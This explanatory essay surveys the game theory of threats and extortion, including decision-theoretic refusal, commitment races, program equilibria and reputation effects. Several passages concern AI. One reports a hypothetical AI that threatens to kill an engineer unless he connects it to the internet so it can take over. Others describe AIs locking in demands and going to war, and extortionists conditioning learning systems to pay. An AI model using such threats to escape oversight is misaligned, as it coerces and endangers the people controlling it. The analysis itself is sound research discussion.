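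Bob also has to know Alice's payoffs, and she has a reason to mislead him about them. If she convinces him that pressing the button costs her $2,000, he will think he can safely pay as often as two thirds of the time. If he pays that often and her true cost is $500, she makes an average of $500 per threat. A target that knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs cannot calculate a safe probability of paying, so under the proposal it refuses.

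Repeated demands cause another problem. Suppose Bob pays one time in three, and Alice asks again after a refusal before carrying out her threat. If he makes a fresh random choice each time, the chance that he pays rises to 5/9, and she expects to gain about $333. To prevent this, he would have to treat her second demand as part of the first and give the same answer. But that would be a mistake if she had returned with an honest, better offer, and he may not be able to tell the difference.

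The calculation also assumes that Alice will press. If the chance that she will is only 50%, a refusal costs her $250 on average, and the highest safe chance of payment drops from 33% to 20%. If she will never press, threatening costs her nothing and any chance of payment makes it worthwhile, but Bob loses nothing by refusing.

### Threateners who don't predict

So far the threatener has chosen her targets by predicting what they would do. To see how much depends on this, suppose Bob is choosing between always paying and always refusing. Each threat costs him $1,000 if he pays and $10,000 if he refuses and Alice presses. By Yudkowsky and Soares's method, refusing is better only if it makes threats more than ten times rarer. If it prevented 80% of them, paying would still be better. In the blackmail dilemma, refusing has to make threats more than a thousand times rarer. How strongly real threateners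 respond to refusal is an empirical question.

A ransomware gang that attacks every computer it can reach doesn't respond to any one victim's policy. A policy of refusing can't prevent the attack, so a functional agent that considered only its own losses would pay if it expected to get its data back. With Alice's payoffs, though, a gang that threatened everyone would lose money once more than two thirds of its victims refused. But a single victim bears all the losses from its own refusal and gets only a small part of the benefit, unless its decision is correlated with those of many others.

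Other threateners use rough signs to predict how a target will respond. MacAskill points out that a predictor could do better than chance by knowing whether someone is Scottish or English, if the two groups tend to choose differently. Likewise, an extortionist might target elderly people because they usually pay. That prediction doesn't depend on an individual's decision procedure, so on the most natural reading, functional decision theory treats the link as a mere statistical regularity and recommends that an elderly target pay. Demski suggests that some connection may remain, because whatever makes members of a group choose alike may also influence the person deciding, though he accepts that this connection could be too weak to matter. It is also unclear how to tell in general whether a prediction depends on an agent's decision procedure. *Pragmatic FDT* recommends ordinary testing, such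 as looking for cases where one changes without the other, and using causal reasoning when no usable link is found.

In the extreme case, a boulder is rolling toward a car. It will keep rolling whatever the driver's policy is, so the driver should swerve. This gives a threatener a reason to make herself as unresponsive as possible, by committing to her threat before she knows how anyone will respond. Defenders of refusal answer that a target should swerve for natural boulders but not for people who have made themselves unresponsive to get the target to swerve. However, refusing can do the target great harm if the threatener has already committed.

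### Demands that aren't threats

A policy of refusing threats could also cover too much. A bank that says it will repossess a house if the owner stops paying the mortgage sounds threatening, but it would repossess even if the warning never changed anyone's behaviour, because repossession recovers some of its money. An owner who ignored the warning on principle would lose the house. Similarly, a landlord evicts a tenant who doesn't pay to find one who will.

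Alice, by contrast, would not want to press her button if she couldn't influence Bob. So a target can ask whether the other side would want to follow through even without that influence. Sometimes the motives are mixed. Imprisoning a burglar directly prevents burglaries, but it is also partly meant to deter other people. A burglar who refused on principle to be influenced by the deterrent part would still go to prison, because the state has enough other reasons to imprison him.

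A threatener can also disguise a threat as the other kind of demand. Suppose Alice hires an agent, pays him a bonus for every button he presses, and gives him no authority to negotiate. Pressing is now in his interest, so someone who looked only at his payoffs would conclude that he was not making a threat. To recognize the threat, the target would have to know who set up the bonus and why, and it may have no way of finding out.

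### Threats the target can't recognise

In implicit extortion, the extortionist harms the target whenever it fails to do what he wants, and waits for it to learn, without ever announcing a threat. This is a particular danger for reinforcement learning systems, which try out actions and repeat those that lead to high rewards. Suppose someone asks such a system for $100 every day, and launches a cyberattack on any day it doesn't pay. A person would recognise this as extortion, but the system may learn only that its rewards are higher on days when it pays. A subtler extortionist might run a smear campaign every time a company changes its product, and the company may conclude that its customers dislike change.

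Suppose the program has learned to pay but still refuses one time in ten because it occasionally experiments. Each time it refuses, the extortionist spends $500 to do it $150 of damage. Over ten demands, he collects $900, spends $500 and keeps $400. The program learns that paying costs it $100 and refusing costs it $150, so it keeps paying.

Whether this is profitable depends on two ratios. Payment efficiency is what the extortionist gains from a payment divided by what it costs the target, which here is 100/100, or 1. Destructive efficiency is the damage to the target divided by what it costs him to inflict, which is 150/500, or 0.3. He can make a profit if the two multiplied together come to more than the share of occasions on which the target refuses. Here that is 0.3 against 0.1. (Strictly, the threshold is the number of refusals divided by the number of payments, or about 0.11, but the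 difference is small when refusals are rare.)

This scheme works because the target program pays 90% of the time, though by Baumann's conditions it looks hopeless. Each payment earns the extortionist only a fifth of what each punishment costs him, so r₁ is 0.2, and Baumann's t, which is the same as destructive efficiency, is 0.3. Both are well below 1. By the formula for Bob's safe chance of payment, the extortionist breaks even when the program pays 1/1.2, or 83%, of the time, so he would lose money if it refused more than one time in six. But each refusal costs the program $50 more than paying would, and it benefits only if he eventually gives up, which may be far too late for it to connect the benefit to its refusals.

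Extortion is most expensive at the beginning, when the target hasn't yet learned to pay and the extortionist has to punish it constantly. He can avoid much of this by starting with rewards. For example, he might send the program $20 each time it sends him $10, reduce the reward once it pays regularly, and only then start punishing it when it stops.

A functional or updateless agent could also give in to a threat that it mistakes for a fact of nature. It refuses threats because it sees that giving in attracts them, but it can't apply that reasoning to something it doesn't recognise as a threat. It also can't ignore every bad result it doesn't understand, because agents learn much of what they know about the world by noticing that some things tend to go badly. Spite gives people some protection, as does their ability to work out that someone may be manipulating them. But an organisation that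 drops a practice because it has always gone badly, without knowing why, could be giving in to someone it has never heard of.

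## The view that prediction and commitment leave threats possible

Bob's disposition to refuse protects him if Alice predicts it before she chooses her policy. But if she first commits to pressing the button after any refusal, and Bob can verify this, he has to adapt to her policy.

In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann considers two agents, Alice and Bob, who can read each other's source code and simulate each other perfectly. If Alice foresees that Bob won't give in to a threat, she might leave him alone. Baumann finds it just as plausible that Alice will commit to carrying out her threat, and that Bob will foresee this and give in. He concludes that the case has no obvious solution, and that better prediction on both sides might help either threateners or targets.

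Alice and Bob's similar reasoning doesn't settle the matter either. Near-copies in a prisoner's dilemma can each ask what would happen if both cooperated, because they face the same choice, but Alice and Bob face different ones. If both conclude that they should commit first, Alice commits to pressing and Bob to refusing, which is the worst outcome for both. Each can foresee this, but they can't tell from their similarity which of them should back down.

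### Why the better predictor may be worse off

Sometimes only one side can predict the other. Baumann's example is an advanced AI system that predicts people perfectly while they can't predict it. Baumann reports an argument that this favours the people, though one would expect it to favour the AI.

Suppose Alice can simulate Bob, but Bob can't predict Alice. If Bob firmly decides never to pay, Alice sees this and has no reason to threaten him. If Alice firmly decides to carry out her threat whenever he refuses, Bob can't see that she has, so her decision doesn't change what he does. Only Bob can make commitments that the other side can verify, which gives him something like the advantage of moving first. If Bob were the good predictor and Alice the bad one, the advantage would be hers, because he would see that she had committed to carrying out her threat, and he would pay.

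A bad predictor has the advantage only if it has committed itself. If Bob is still wavering, Alice can use her simulation of him to find the demand and the wording that will make him give in. Baumann imagines an AI that needs internet access to take over the world. It tells an engineer to connect it, and threatens to kill him if he refuses and it later gets out some other way. The AI would gain nothing by killing him after it had taken over, and he may be able to switch it off, but Baumann still guesses that a superintelligent AI could make most people give in if they hadn't prepared.

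A good predictor can also protect itself by committing before it predicts the other agent. If Alice commits to her threat before she simulates Bob, his refusal can't influence her commitment. Bob has the same reason to commit before thinking about Alice.

### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. He calls them bullies because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless they have enough of a reputation to protect. Among such agents, whoever commits first can largely control what the others do. In Chicken, for example, where two drivers head toward each other and each hopes the other will swerve, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins.

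Being "first" here depends on what an agent knows when it commits, not on clock time. Each agent learns about the others as it thinks, and it adapts to any commitments it learns about. An agent therefore puts itself at a disadvantage by thinking about the others before binding itself, even if it does all its thinking years before they exist. So each has an incentive to commit early, when it still knows little. Kokotajlo adds that becoming updateless amounts to making a great many commitments at once, so there is a race to become updateless too.

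The danger is that two agents each commit without knowing about the other's commitment, like two drivers who throw out their steering wheels at the same moment. This can happen even when both have good intentions. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AIs each decide to resist bullies and punish them heavily. Each counts a demand as bullying if it exceeds a fair share, but they use different formulas for fair division. When they meet years later, each regards the other's reasonable request as bullying, and they go to war.

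A 2026 research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AIs, gives a simpler example. Two AIs are dividing a resource, and each can lock a successor into demanding 60% of it. Verifying what the other has done takes time, so both may lock in the demand before either learns that the other has too.

To see why they might take the risk, suppose AIs that haven't made binding commitments split the resource evenly, and a conflict destroys all of it.

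| | The other AI has not locked in | The other AI has locked in 60% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This AI waits | 50% | 40% |
| This AI locks in 60% | 60% | Nothing |

If an AI thinks there is a chance p that the other has already locked in, it should expect 60 × (1 − p) from locking in and 50 × (1 − p) + 40 × p from waiting. Locking in is better whenever p is below 20%. If each AI locks in exactly 20% of the time, neither can do better by changing its behaviour, and they destroy the resource in 4% of cases. Each then gets 48% on average, compared with the 50% it would get for certain if neither could commit.

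Correlation helps here because the two AIs face the same choice. If each is 80% likely to do whatever the other does, an evidential agent should expect only 12% from locking in and 48% from waiting, so it waits. That gives some hope for races between equals who reason alike, but correlation helps much less with Alice and Bob because only one of them has a button.

An obvious remedy, making the commitment conditional, can be exploited. Each AI could demand 60% but back down if it verified that the other had made an incompatible commitment. But an AI that knows a high demand will make its counterpart back down should make one. The agenda points out that each AI may therefore decide to keep its commitment unconditional. A rule that commitments bind only after a delay, so that everyone can compare them and withdraw, has a similar weakness, since agents could race to be the one who visibly won't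 withdraw.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that a superintelligent AI ("ASI") could avoid simulating others until it had committed. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, but still thought the proposal might keep a slight conflict between two commitments from turning into a disaster.

Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races are a serious problem. Brutal threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people today, and one might expect the same of AIs. He answers that people find it hard to bind themselves, whereas an AI could do so by changing its code. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and she was lucky that she couldn't commit to it. Some AIs may also be harder to retaliate against than people, or care less about their reputations.

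### Making failed bargains less harmful

Even agents who can make credible joint commitments may not agree on a deal. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out that the agents may disagree about what would happen without one. If Alice is sure that Bob would pay, and Bob is sure that Alice would back down, there may be no deal that both prefer to having none.

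A safe Pareto improvement avoids this by changing how the agents bargain so that everyone does at least as well as before, whatever their original strategies were. The agents don't have to agree on what is fair or who would have won. Sauerberg and Oesterheld have the agents commit to turning each outcome of a substitute game into one that is better for everybody, then play that game, which has the same strategic structure as the original.

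The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a version for agents that bargain through programs. Suppose one program demands 50% and the other 80%, and the second will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get its way. Each agent can add a clause that commits it to fight without the device if the other has the same clause and they still end up in conflict. The demands stay at 50% and 80%, so neither side gives up any bargaining power, but the conflict does less damage. Another approach, the surrogate goal, diverts threats onto something that matters less.

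Measures like these make failed threats less destructive without making threats less common. They could also make demands larger, since an agent that expects a milder conflict may be willing to risk one. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects agents to take part only if this doesn't encourage the other side to demand more, and says it is still unclear how agents would check that.

### Programs that read each other

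Program games are a mathematical model of Baumann's agents with visible source code. Each player of an ordinary game submits a program that chooses an action for them, and the program can read the other players' programs before it chooses. The players then get the original game's payoffs for those actions. The programs are in program equilibrium if no player could do better by submitting a different program while the others kept theirs.

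Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, introduced the idea with the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both players submit the program "if the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise defect". The programs match, so both cooperate. If one player submits a different program, the other's program defects, and the player who switched can get no more than the payoff for mutual defection. Both players therefore keep the program and cooperate, even though they play the game only once.

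Tennenholtz then proves a much more general result, of the kind that game theorists call a folk theorem. A player's minimax payoff is the most she can get when all the others are doing their best to keep her payoff down. The theorem says that any combination of strategies that gives every player at least her minimax payoff is the result of some program equilibrium. The proof has three steps:

1. All players submit the same program. It lists what each player should do in the chosen outcome and, for each player, how the others can hold her to her minimax payoff.
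2. If all the texts match, each program carries out its own part of the chosen outcome.
3. If one player's text is different, the other programs punish her. She then gets at most her minimax payoff, so she gains nothing by submitting a different program.

Any punishment that holds a player to her minimax payoff is sufficient, no matter how much it harms the players who carry it out. They suffer that harm only if someone doesn't submit the expected program.

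Suppose Bob's program can pay Alice any amount from nothing to $10,000, and Alice's program can press the button. Alice's minimax payoff is the $10,000 she already has, since the worst Bob can do is pay her nothing. Bob's is zero, because Alice can always press. So every payment from $0 to $10,000 results from some program equilibrium. For a payment of $1,000, Alice can submit a program that presses unless Bob's program is the one that pays her $1,000, and Bob can submit a program that pays $1,000 only if Alice's program is that one. If Bob changed his program, he would lose everything, and if Alice changed hers, she would lose the $1,000. The same construction works for a demand of $9,000.

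It also works for no payment at all. Bob can submit a program that never pays, and Alice one that never presses. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) proves that any Nash equilibrium in which the players don't randomise is also a program equilibrium, because each player can submit a program that ignores the others and always takes the same action. The theorem therefore shows that extortion, peace and everything in between are all stable when the two sides can read each other's programs, but it doesn't predict that Alice will extort Bob. Players in the prisoner's dilemma both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, but Alice and Bob have no such shared preference, because every extra dollar for her is a dollar less for him.

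Tennenholtz's programs are also fragile. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes that if two people write slightly different versions of the cooperative program, the programs will defect against each other. With extortion this would be worse, since even a stray comma in Bob's program would make Alice's program press the button. Programs that simulate each other instead of comparing texts are more robust, but the paper finds that in two-player games its conditions for equilibrium between such programs still allow a wide range of outcomes. With some technical qualifications, both players must do better than their minimax payoffs and there must be no way to make both better off, and neither requirement excludes extortion.

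### Threats between agents whose decisions are correlated

Agents who can't read each other's programs may still have correlated decisions. A Nash equilibrium can't represent this, because it assumes that a player who changes her action learns nothing about what the others will do. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn proposed an alternative for such cases. Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, starts from a single set of probabilities for every combination of actions. These form a dependency equilibrium if each player expects at least as much from any action she might take as from any alternative, judging each action by what the others are likely to do given that she takes it. For an action a that has some probability and any alternative a′, the condition is

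Σ P(b | a) × u(a, b) ≥ Σ P(b | a′) × u(a′, b),

where u is her payoff and each sum runs over the other player's actions b. The same must hold for the other player.

P(b | a′) is undefined when the alternative a′ has probability zero. Spohn therefore gives every action a positive probability and lets the probabilities of the unwanted ones shrink toward zero. Take a prisoner's dilemma where each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and suppose both cooperate with probability 99% and both defect with probability 1%. Each player then expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. As the 1% shrinks to zero, mutual cooperation becomes a dependency equilibrium.

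Spohn had the idea of dependency equilibria 24 years before he published it, but set it aside because it seemed to make no sense. If each player's action depends on the other's, each seems to cause the other. He later answered that a common cause could produce both players' decisions, correlating them without either affecting the other. In more recent work on learning agents, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* shows how to express any dependency equilibrium as a version of its own equilibrium in which the players share a source of correlation.

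Treutlein's *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) uses dependency equilibria to study ECL, the cooperation between distant agents that Oesterheld proposed. These agents have to settle on a compromise without talking, so Treutlein treats the problem as one of bargaining. He favours the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the outcome that maximises the product of the players' gains over the disagreement point, the outcome they expect if they reach no agreement.

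Threats matter here because they can move the disagreement point. In this example from Treutlein, with names added, Bob's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Alice helps | Alice does nothing | Alice harms Bob |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bob helps | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | −4, 2 |
| Bob does nothing | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |

Each agent does best by doing nothing, whatever the other does, so the only Nash equilibrium gives them 3 each. With this equilibrium as the disagreement point, the Nash bargaining solution is for both to help and get 4 each.

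Now suppose Alice's fallback is to harm Bob. If they don't agree, she gets 2 instead of 3, and Bob gets −3 instead of 3. The product to maximise is now (Bob's payoff + 3) × (Alice's payoff − 2). It is largest when Bob always helps and Alice helps a quarter of the time, which gives Bob 2.5 and Alice 4.75. Bob does worse than the 3 he would have got if they had ignored each other.

John Nash, who devised the bargaining solution, also studied the game in which players choose their fallbacks to get a better bargain. A threat point is a disagreement point where neither player could get a better bargain by switching fallbacks. In the example, the threat point is the outcome where Bob does nothing and Alice harms him.

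Treutlein proves that the Nash bargaining solution based on a threat point is always a dependency equilibrium (Proposition 61) by constructing beliefs that support the bargain. Each player believes that if she keeps to her part, the other will too, and that if she does anything else, the other will carry out the threat. Given these beliefs, Bob expects 2.5 from keeping to the bargain and at most −3 from anything else, while Alice expects 4.75 and at most 3, respectively.

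This works in every game. If a player could do better than the bargain by taking some other action while the other player carried out the threat, she could have chosen that action as her fallback. The Nash bargaining solution never gives anyone less than the disagreement point does, so she would have got a better bargain. But at a threat point no player can get a better bargain by changing her fallback, so no such action exists.

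The proposition shows only that reasoning from correlation is compatible with giving in to threats. This is a weak result, because dependency equilibria include a huge range of outcomes. In this example, they include both the fair bargain of 4 each and the Nash equilibrium of 3 each. Treutlein himself says that the definition does little to narrow down the possibilities. The result depends entirely on the assumed beliefs, and the proposition gives no reason why Bob should believe that refusing makes it likely that Alice will harm him. He could equally well believe that if he refuses such bargains, agents like Alice won't have chosen harmful fallbacks.

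Treutlein has his own reservations about threat points, which make sense only if the players can commit to harmful fallbacks, and people often can't. He also thinks it reasonable to assume that rational agents would refuse to give in to coercion, in which case threats shouldn't count when calculating the gains from a deal. Nobody can make an explicit threat in ECL, so he thinks threats are probably even less relevant there than in ordinary bargaining. He doesn't rule them out, because real bargaining can't happen in ECL either, and he still finds bargaining a useful model.

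Leaving threats out of the disagreement point isn't straightforward with more than two players. In another of Treutlein's examples, three players who each pursue their own goals get 5, 5 and 15. An agreement could give them 6, 6 and 17, which is better for all three. But the first two could cooperate with each other and get 8 each, which leaves the third with only 5. They aren't trying to hurt the third player, who had just happened to benefit from their separate projects. No possible agreement gives the third player at least 15 and the other two at least 8. Treutlein suggests a different disagreement point, based on the worst that others might do to a player while sensibly pursuing their own interests rather than acting out of spite.

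### Bargaining rules that reward threats less

Some theorists have looked for a bargaining rule that gives threats as little influence as possible. The CoCo value, short for "cooperative-competitive", is a useful starting point because it gives threats so much influence. It applies when players can pay each other. They choose the actions that produce the most money in total, then divide it according to how they would do in a contest where each tries to finish as far ahead of the other as possible.

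In that contest, Alice would press her button, which would leave her with $9,500 and Bob with nothing. If she doesn't press, they have $20,000 between them, which is $10,500 more. They split this gain evenly, so Alice ends up with $14,750 and Bob with $5,250. Bob has to pay her $4,750, nearly five times what she originally demanded. If he had $100,000 and the button destroyed all of it, he would have to pay $49,750. This rule gives people a reason to invent more destructive buttons, even though nobody ever presses them.

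The rule follows from a few plausible principles. The problem is the principle that having more options should never leave a player worse off, which fails in Chicken. A driver whose car never had a steering wheel will do well, because any sensible opponent will swerve. If someone installs a wheel, the opponent can start demanding that this driver swerve some of the time. There may be good reason to make way for a driver who truly can't turn, but it no longer applies once the driver can.

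Another approach uses a disagreement point where each player does what is best for herself given what the other does. Alice wouldn't press her button if talks broke down, so Bob would owe her nothing. However, many games have several such points, and the players may disagree about which one to use.

The ROSE value, proposed in 2022, is meant to avoid both problems. It averages over the different orders in which players might take the initiative, rather than using a contest in which they try to hurt each other. The proposal includes a proof that giving players buttons that destroy each other's payoffs doesn't change what anyone gets, however powerful the buttons are, so Alice's button should gain her nothing.

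A player can still charge for giving up something she wants. Suppose Alice could gain $10 by doing something that costs Bob $100. Under the CoCo value, he would pay her $55 not to do it. Under the ROSE value, he would pay her about the $10 she gives up, so she has no reason to look for ways of hurting him more.

The proof doesn't cover conditional threats, a weakness its author admits. Alice might build a machine that harms Bob only if he takes certain actions. Mathematically, this is hard to distinguish from an offer to reward him for taking other actions, which a good bargaining rule should allow. The author later reported finding a rule that avoids the problem, but said it still needed a lot of work. Some games also have more than one ROSE solution, so the players would have to bargain over which to use.

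Resistance to threats can also hurt honest traders. If a baker has already baked a loaf and can only sell it or throw it away, he gets about a cent for it under the ROSE value. He gains nothing by throwing it away, so he can't charge the buyer for not doing so. To cover his costs, he would have to agree on a price before he started baking.

A rule of this kind works best if both sides follow it. A target can follow one alone by refusing any demand that exceeds what the rule allows. But if the threatener has already committed to a different rule, the result is again Kokotajlo's war between two ideas of fairness.

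### Extortion by reward

*Non-coercive extortion in game theory* (Ramírez, Nagel and colleagues, 2025) shows that an extortionist can make money by threatening to reward a second player rather than to punish the target. The extortionist demands a fee from the target and promises that, if the target doesn't pay, the second player will get a bonus for taking a particular action. The bonus would change what the second player does and leave the target worse off.

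They apply this to games with two players who have two actions each. For example, suppose Bob can work at home or in the library, and his neighbour Carol can keep quiet or play loud music. Alice is an outsider.

| | Carol keeps quiet | Carol plays music |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bob works at home | Bob $100, Carol $50 | Bob $40, Carol $40 |
| Bob goes to the library | Bob $60, Carol $50 | Bob $60, Carol $40 |

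If Alice does nothing, Carol keeps quiet and Bob works at home. Suppose Alice commits to paying Carol $15 for playing music unless Bob pays Alice $30. If Bob refuses, Carol gets $55 by playing music and $50 by keeping quiet, so she plays music. Bob then goes to the library and makes $60. If he pays Alice, he makes $70 after the payment, so he pays. Alice collects $30 and pays Carol nothing.

Ramírez and colleagues work out the limits of the scheme. The fee must be less than the target would lose if the other player switched, which is $40 here. The bonus must be more than the other player gives up by switching, whether or not the target changes his own behaviour in response. Here that is $10 in either case. The game must have exactly one Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises, both before and after the bonus is added, because otherwise the target can't be sure what would happen if he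 declined. This excludes Chicken, which has two. The extortionist can be one of the players, and in some games the target can also be the person who would get the bonus.

Alice still has the usual credibility problem, because giving Carol $15 gains her nothing once Bob has declined. The researchers assume she is bound to pay, and suggest that smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that make payments automatically, could bind her in practice. They also assume that Bob decides only after she has committed. If he had visibly bound himself to decline such offers, Alice would have lost $15 by making one. So the result shows how little an extortionist needs once she has committed first, without establishing that she would be able to.

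A target looking for punishments could easily miss this kind of extortion, because Alice never proposes to harm anyone. Bob can still detect it by asking whether Alice would want to follow through if she couldn't influence him. She wouldn't, since she has no other reason to pay for Carol's music. Carol has no cause to complain about the threat, because she ends up $5 better off if Bob refuses and Alice keeps her word.

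## The view that the number of onlookers decides

Once Bob has refused, Alice gains nothing by pressing her button if they are alone. If other potential targets are watching, she may have an ordinary reason to press it. Stuart Armstrong makes this argument in his essay *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*.

Suppose Alice demands $1,000 from each of twenty targets in turn, each of whom has $10,000. Bob is first, and he refuses. Pressing the button costs her $500, but the other nineteen see her do it. If that raises each one's chance of paying by x, she gains 19 × $1,000 × x on average. Even a small x makes pressing worthwhile, as long as it is above 500/19,000, or about 2.6 percentage points.

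She might even want someone to refuse. If ruining Bob makes the other nineteen pay in full, she ends up with $18,500, which is more than the $18,000 she would get if all twenty targets haggled her down to $900 each.

This weakens the protection Bob got from his firm disposition to refuse. Alice may predict his refusal perfectly and threaten him anyway, to influence the other nineteen. His reputation for never giving in could even make him a better example, because ruining him shows that she follows through even when she has no hope of being paid. In the comments on the essay, Armstrong defines extortion as a threat that would be worth making even to someone certain to refuse.

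An audience also complicates the earlier test for telling threats from honest warnings, which was whether the other side would want to follow through even if it couldn't influence the target. Alice would want to do so even if she couldn't influence Bob, because she could still influence the onlookers. Bob therefore has to ask whether she would follow through if she couldn't influence anybody.

### Threats to wreck a deal

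Armstrong contrasts extortion with brinkmanship, which he defines as threatening to blow up a deal unless the other side improves its offer. He admits that neither word quite matches its ordinary use. His examples of brinkmanship include negotiating a business partnership and splitting a restaurant bill with friends. Someone who wrecks a deal also acquires a reputation, but it doesn't help her, because the other nineteen potential partners don't want to deal with a person like that and offer her fewer and worse deals. A target can therefore commit to rejecting any unfair offer and expect the other side to take the commitment seriously. Armstrong notes that this commitment itself looks a lot like brinkmanship, since it also threatens to end the deal.

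A commenter objected that Walmart, as a very large buyer, had done well by insisting on cut-rate prices. Armstrong replied that this was closer to extortion, because a small supplier with only one possible buyer goes out of business if that buyer refuses to deal. In his example, investigating a supplier costs Walmart $1, and no supplier will sell for less than $10. One supplier offers to sell for $10.50, and Walmart refuses and publicises the refusal. Replacing that supplier will cost at least $11, so Walmart gives up at least 50 cents to make an example of it.

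The commenter then asked why a reputation for wrecking deals should help Walmart if it hurts everyone else. Armstrong answered that suppliers have to deal with Walmart. So the contrast depends much more on whether the onlookers can avoid the threatener than on what kind of threat she makes.

Even an extortionist usually has some onlookers who can avoid her. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann points out that carrying out a threat can earn respect for a mafia member or status for a school bully, but it also shows a willingness to be very uncooperative, which may put off future trading partners. He guesses that these effects on reputation hurt the threatener in most cases, though he says this is far from clear.

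### One or many on each side

Armstrong's predictions depend on how many parties could make such threats and how many could receive them.

| Threateners | Targets | Extortion | Brinkmanship |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | One | Unpredictable | Much the same as extortion |
| One | Many | Works well and is hard to resist | Works badly |
| Many | One | Works badly | Works even worse |
| Many | Many | Hard to predict, with several stable patterns | Works badly |

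The Cold War is his example of the first case. The two superpowers had no other rivals of similar strength to impress, and neither could leave the contest, so the outcome depended heavily on individual decisions and personalities.

One commenter asked who the audience was when a blackmailer threatened to release nude photos. Armstrong answered that it was the other people whose photos the blackmailer had. But the victim can also be the audience, since a blackmailer with several photos of the victim can release one to show that the rest will follow. A single target may therefore be in the same position as the many targets Armstrong describes, if the threatener can do the harm in stages.

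With many threateners and one target, the incentives reverse. A government that pays one group of hostage-takers encourages all the others, so it has reason to refuse even when refusing does great harm. The hostage-takers have no other targets to impress, so they have less reason to carry out their threats. A commenter wondered why France then pays ransoms while Israel sends commandos, and suggested that the two states see their duties to individual citizens differently. The government may also have more than one reason to give in to brinkmanship. Another commenter pointed out that accepting one bad deal doesn't oblige it to accept them from anyone else, whereas paying one extortionist attracts others.

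Armstrong assumes that all the partners are about equally valuable. One commenter argued that if three of the twenty are much larger than the rest, it may be worth risking a deal with one of the three. Success might bring in the other two, and it matters less if the smaller partners become wary.

When there are many agents on both sides, everyone may have a reputation to protect, and an attack may have little to do with its target. Armstrong refers to the hawk-dove game, a standard model in which animals can fight over a resource or back down. *Kin Selection and the Evolution of Social Information Use in Animal Conflict* adds bystanders who watch fights and remember who was aggressive. This generally makes aggression and escalated fights more common, because aggression improves an animal's chances against anyone who saw it. But aggression disappears when the animals that meet are closely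 related.

### The problem of the last target

Making an example of someone is worth less to Alice when fewer targets are left to see it. With nine left, pressing has to raise each one's chance of paying by 5.6 percentage points to be worthwhile. With one left, it has to raise that target's chance by 50 points, and with none left, pressing is a pure loss. The last target can therefore safely refuse. The target before him knows that the last will refuse whatever happens, so Alice would gain nothing by punishing him, and he can refuse too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier target, back to Bob.

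*The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten 1974) describes this problem using a chain store that faces a series of local competitors. Backward induction implies that the store will never fight any of them, though a real store would plausibly fight the first few to scare off the rest.

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that a slight suspicion among competitors that the store enjoys fighting is enough to restore deterrence. A store that doesn't enjoy fighting will still fight while many competitors remain, because backing down once would reveal that it doesn't.

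Kreps and Wilson's result can be applied to Alice. Refusing saves Bob $1,000 if she backs down and costs him an extra $9,000 if she presses the button, so he should refuse only if he thinks the chance of her pressing is below 10%. By their formula, when n targets remain, including the current one, the current target pays if the chance that Alice enjoys pressing is above 0.1ⁿ. If everyone initially puts that chance at 1 in 500, the first eighteen targets pay without her pressing the button, and only the last two refuse.

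Similar results can hold even when every target knows that Alice dislikes pressing, if each isn't sure that the others know it. But Kreps and Wilson suspected that a theorist could get almost any result by choosing the targets' doubt cleverly enough, and they thought game theory offered no guidance on which doubt to choose.

Onlookers may also learn about the threatener in other ways. Dilmé and Kolb (2025), in *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals*, add a public signal after each round with some evidence of whether the store is tough. Full deterrence still occurs only if fighting costs the store less than a certain amount. Above that amount, if competitors are confident enough at the start that the store is ordinary, the first one enters no matter how many others would follow.

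### When the targets refuse together

So far, the onlookers have responded to what Alice does. Suppose instead that all twenty targets reason alike and conclude that they should refuse, regardless of what she has done to anyone else. Bob's refusal is then evidence that the other nineteen will refuse too. If Alice knows this, she can expect pressing to cost her $500 and gain her nothing.

If she thinks there is a 90% chance that the rest will refuse regardless, pressing is worthwhile only if, in the other 10% of cases, it would raise their chances of paying by more than 26 percentage points, ten times the original figure.

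The targets' protection comes from sharing a policy of refusing even after they see Alice press. Correlation alone isn't enough, because nineteen people who are all easily frightened will also choose alike, and they will all pay. The policy of refusing may be expensive until Alice recognises it. If all twenty pay, they lose $20,000 between them, and each time she presses, one of them loses $10,000. Refusing therefore loses them less if she gives up after ruining one person, but more if she ruins three.

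Kreps and Wilson mention a related case in which the competitors are either all weak or all strong, and the chain store doesn't know which. Strong competitors gain by entering even if the store fights them. The store will still often fight the first few, to stop weak competitors from pretending to be strong. So similarity among the targets may do little to help the first ones.

### Refusers in a crowd

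The 2014 forum post *Blackmail, continued* considers what happens when only some targets refuse on principle. Its example is American prosecutors who threaten defendants with a huge number of charges to get them to plead guilty to something less. To keep the threat believable, prosecutors occasionally need to take someone to trial and secure a very harsh sentence. A defendant who announces that he will never accept a plea bargain may make himself the one they choose.

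If every defendant were an updateless agent, they would all refuse and no one would threaten them. But one commenter imagined ten such agents among a thousand causal ones. If Alice threatened all 1,010 people with her button, she would collect $1,000,000 from the thousand who paid and spend only $5,000 ruining the ten who refused. The refusers are too few to make her threats unprofitable, and she can't avoid threatening them unless she can tell who they are.

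Even if Alice can recognise the ten refusers, the other thousand have to know that she can. Otherwise they will see ten people refuse and escape punishment, and may refuse too. The refusers' safety therefore depends partly on what everyone else believes about Alice. The post concludes that even a perfect updateless agent must sometimes give in to blackmail.

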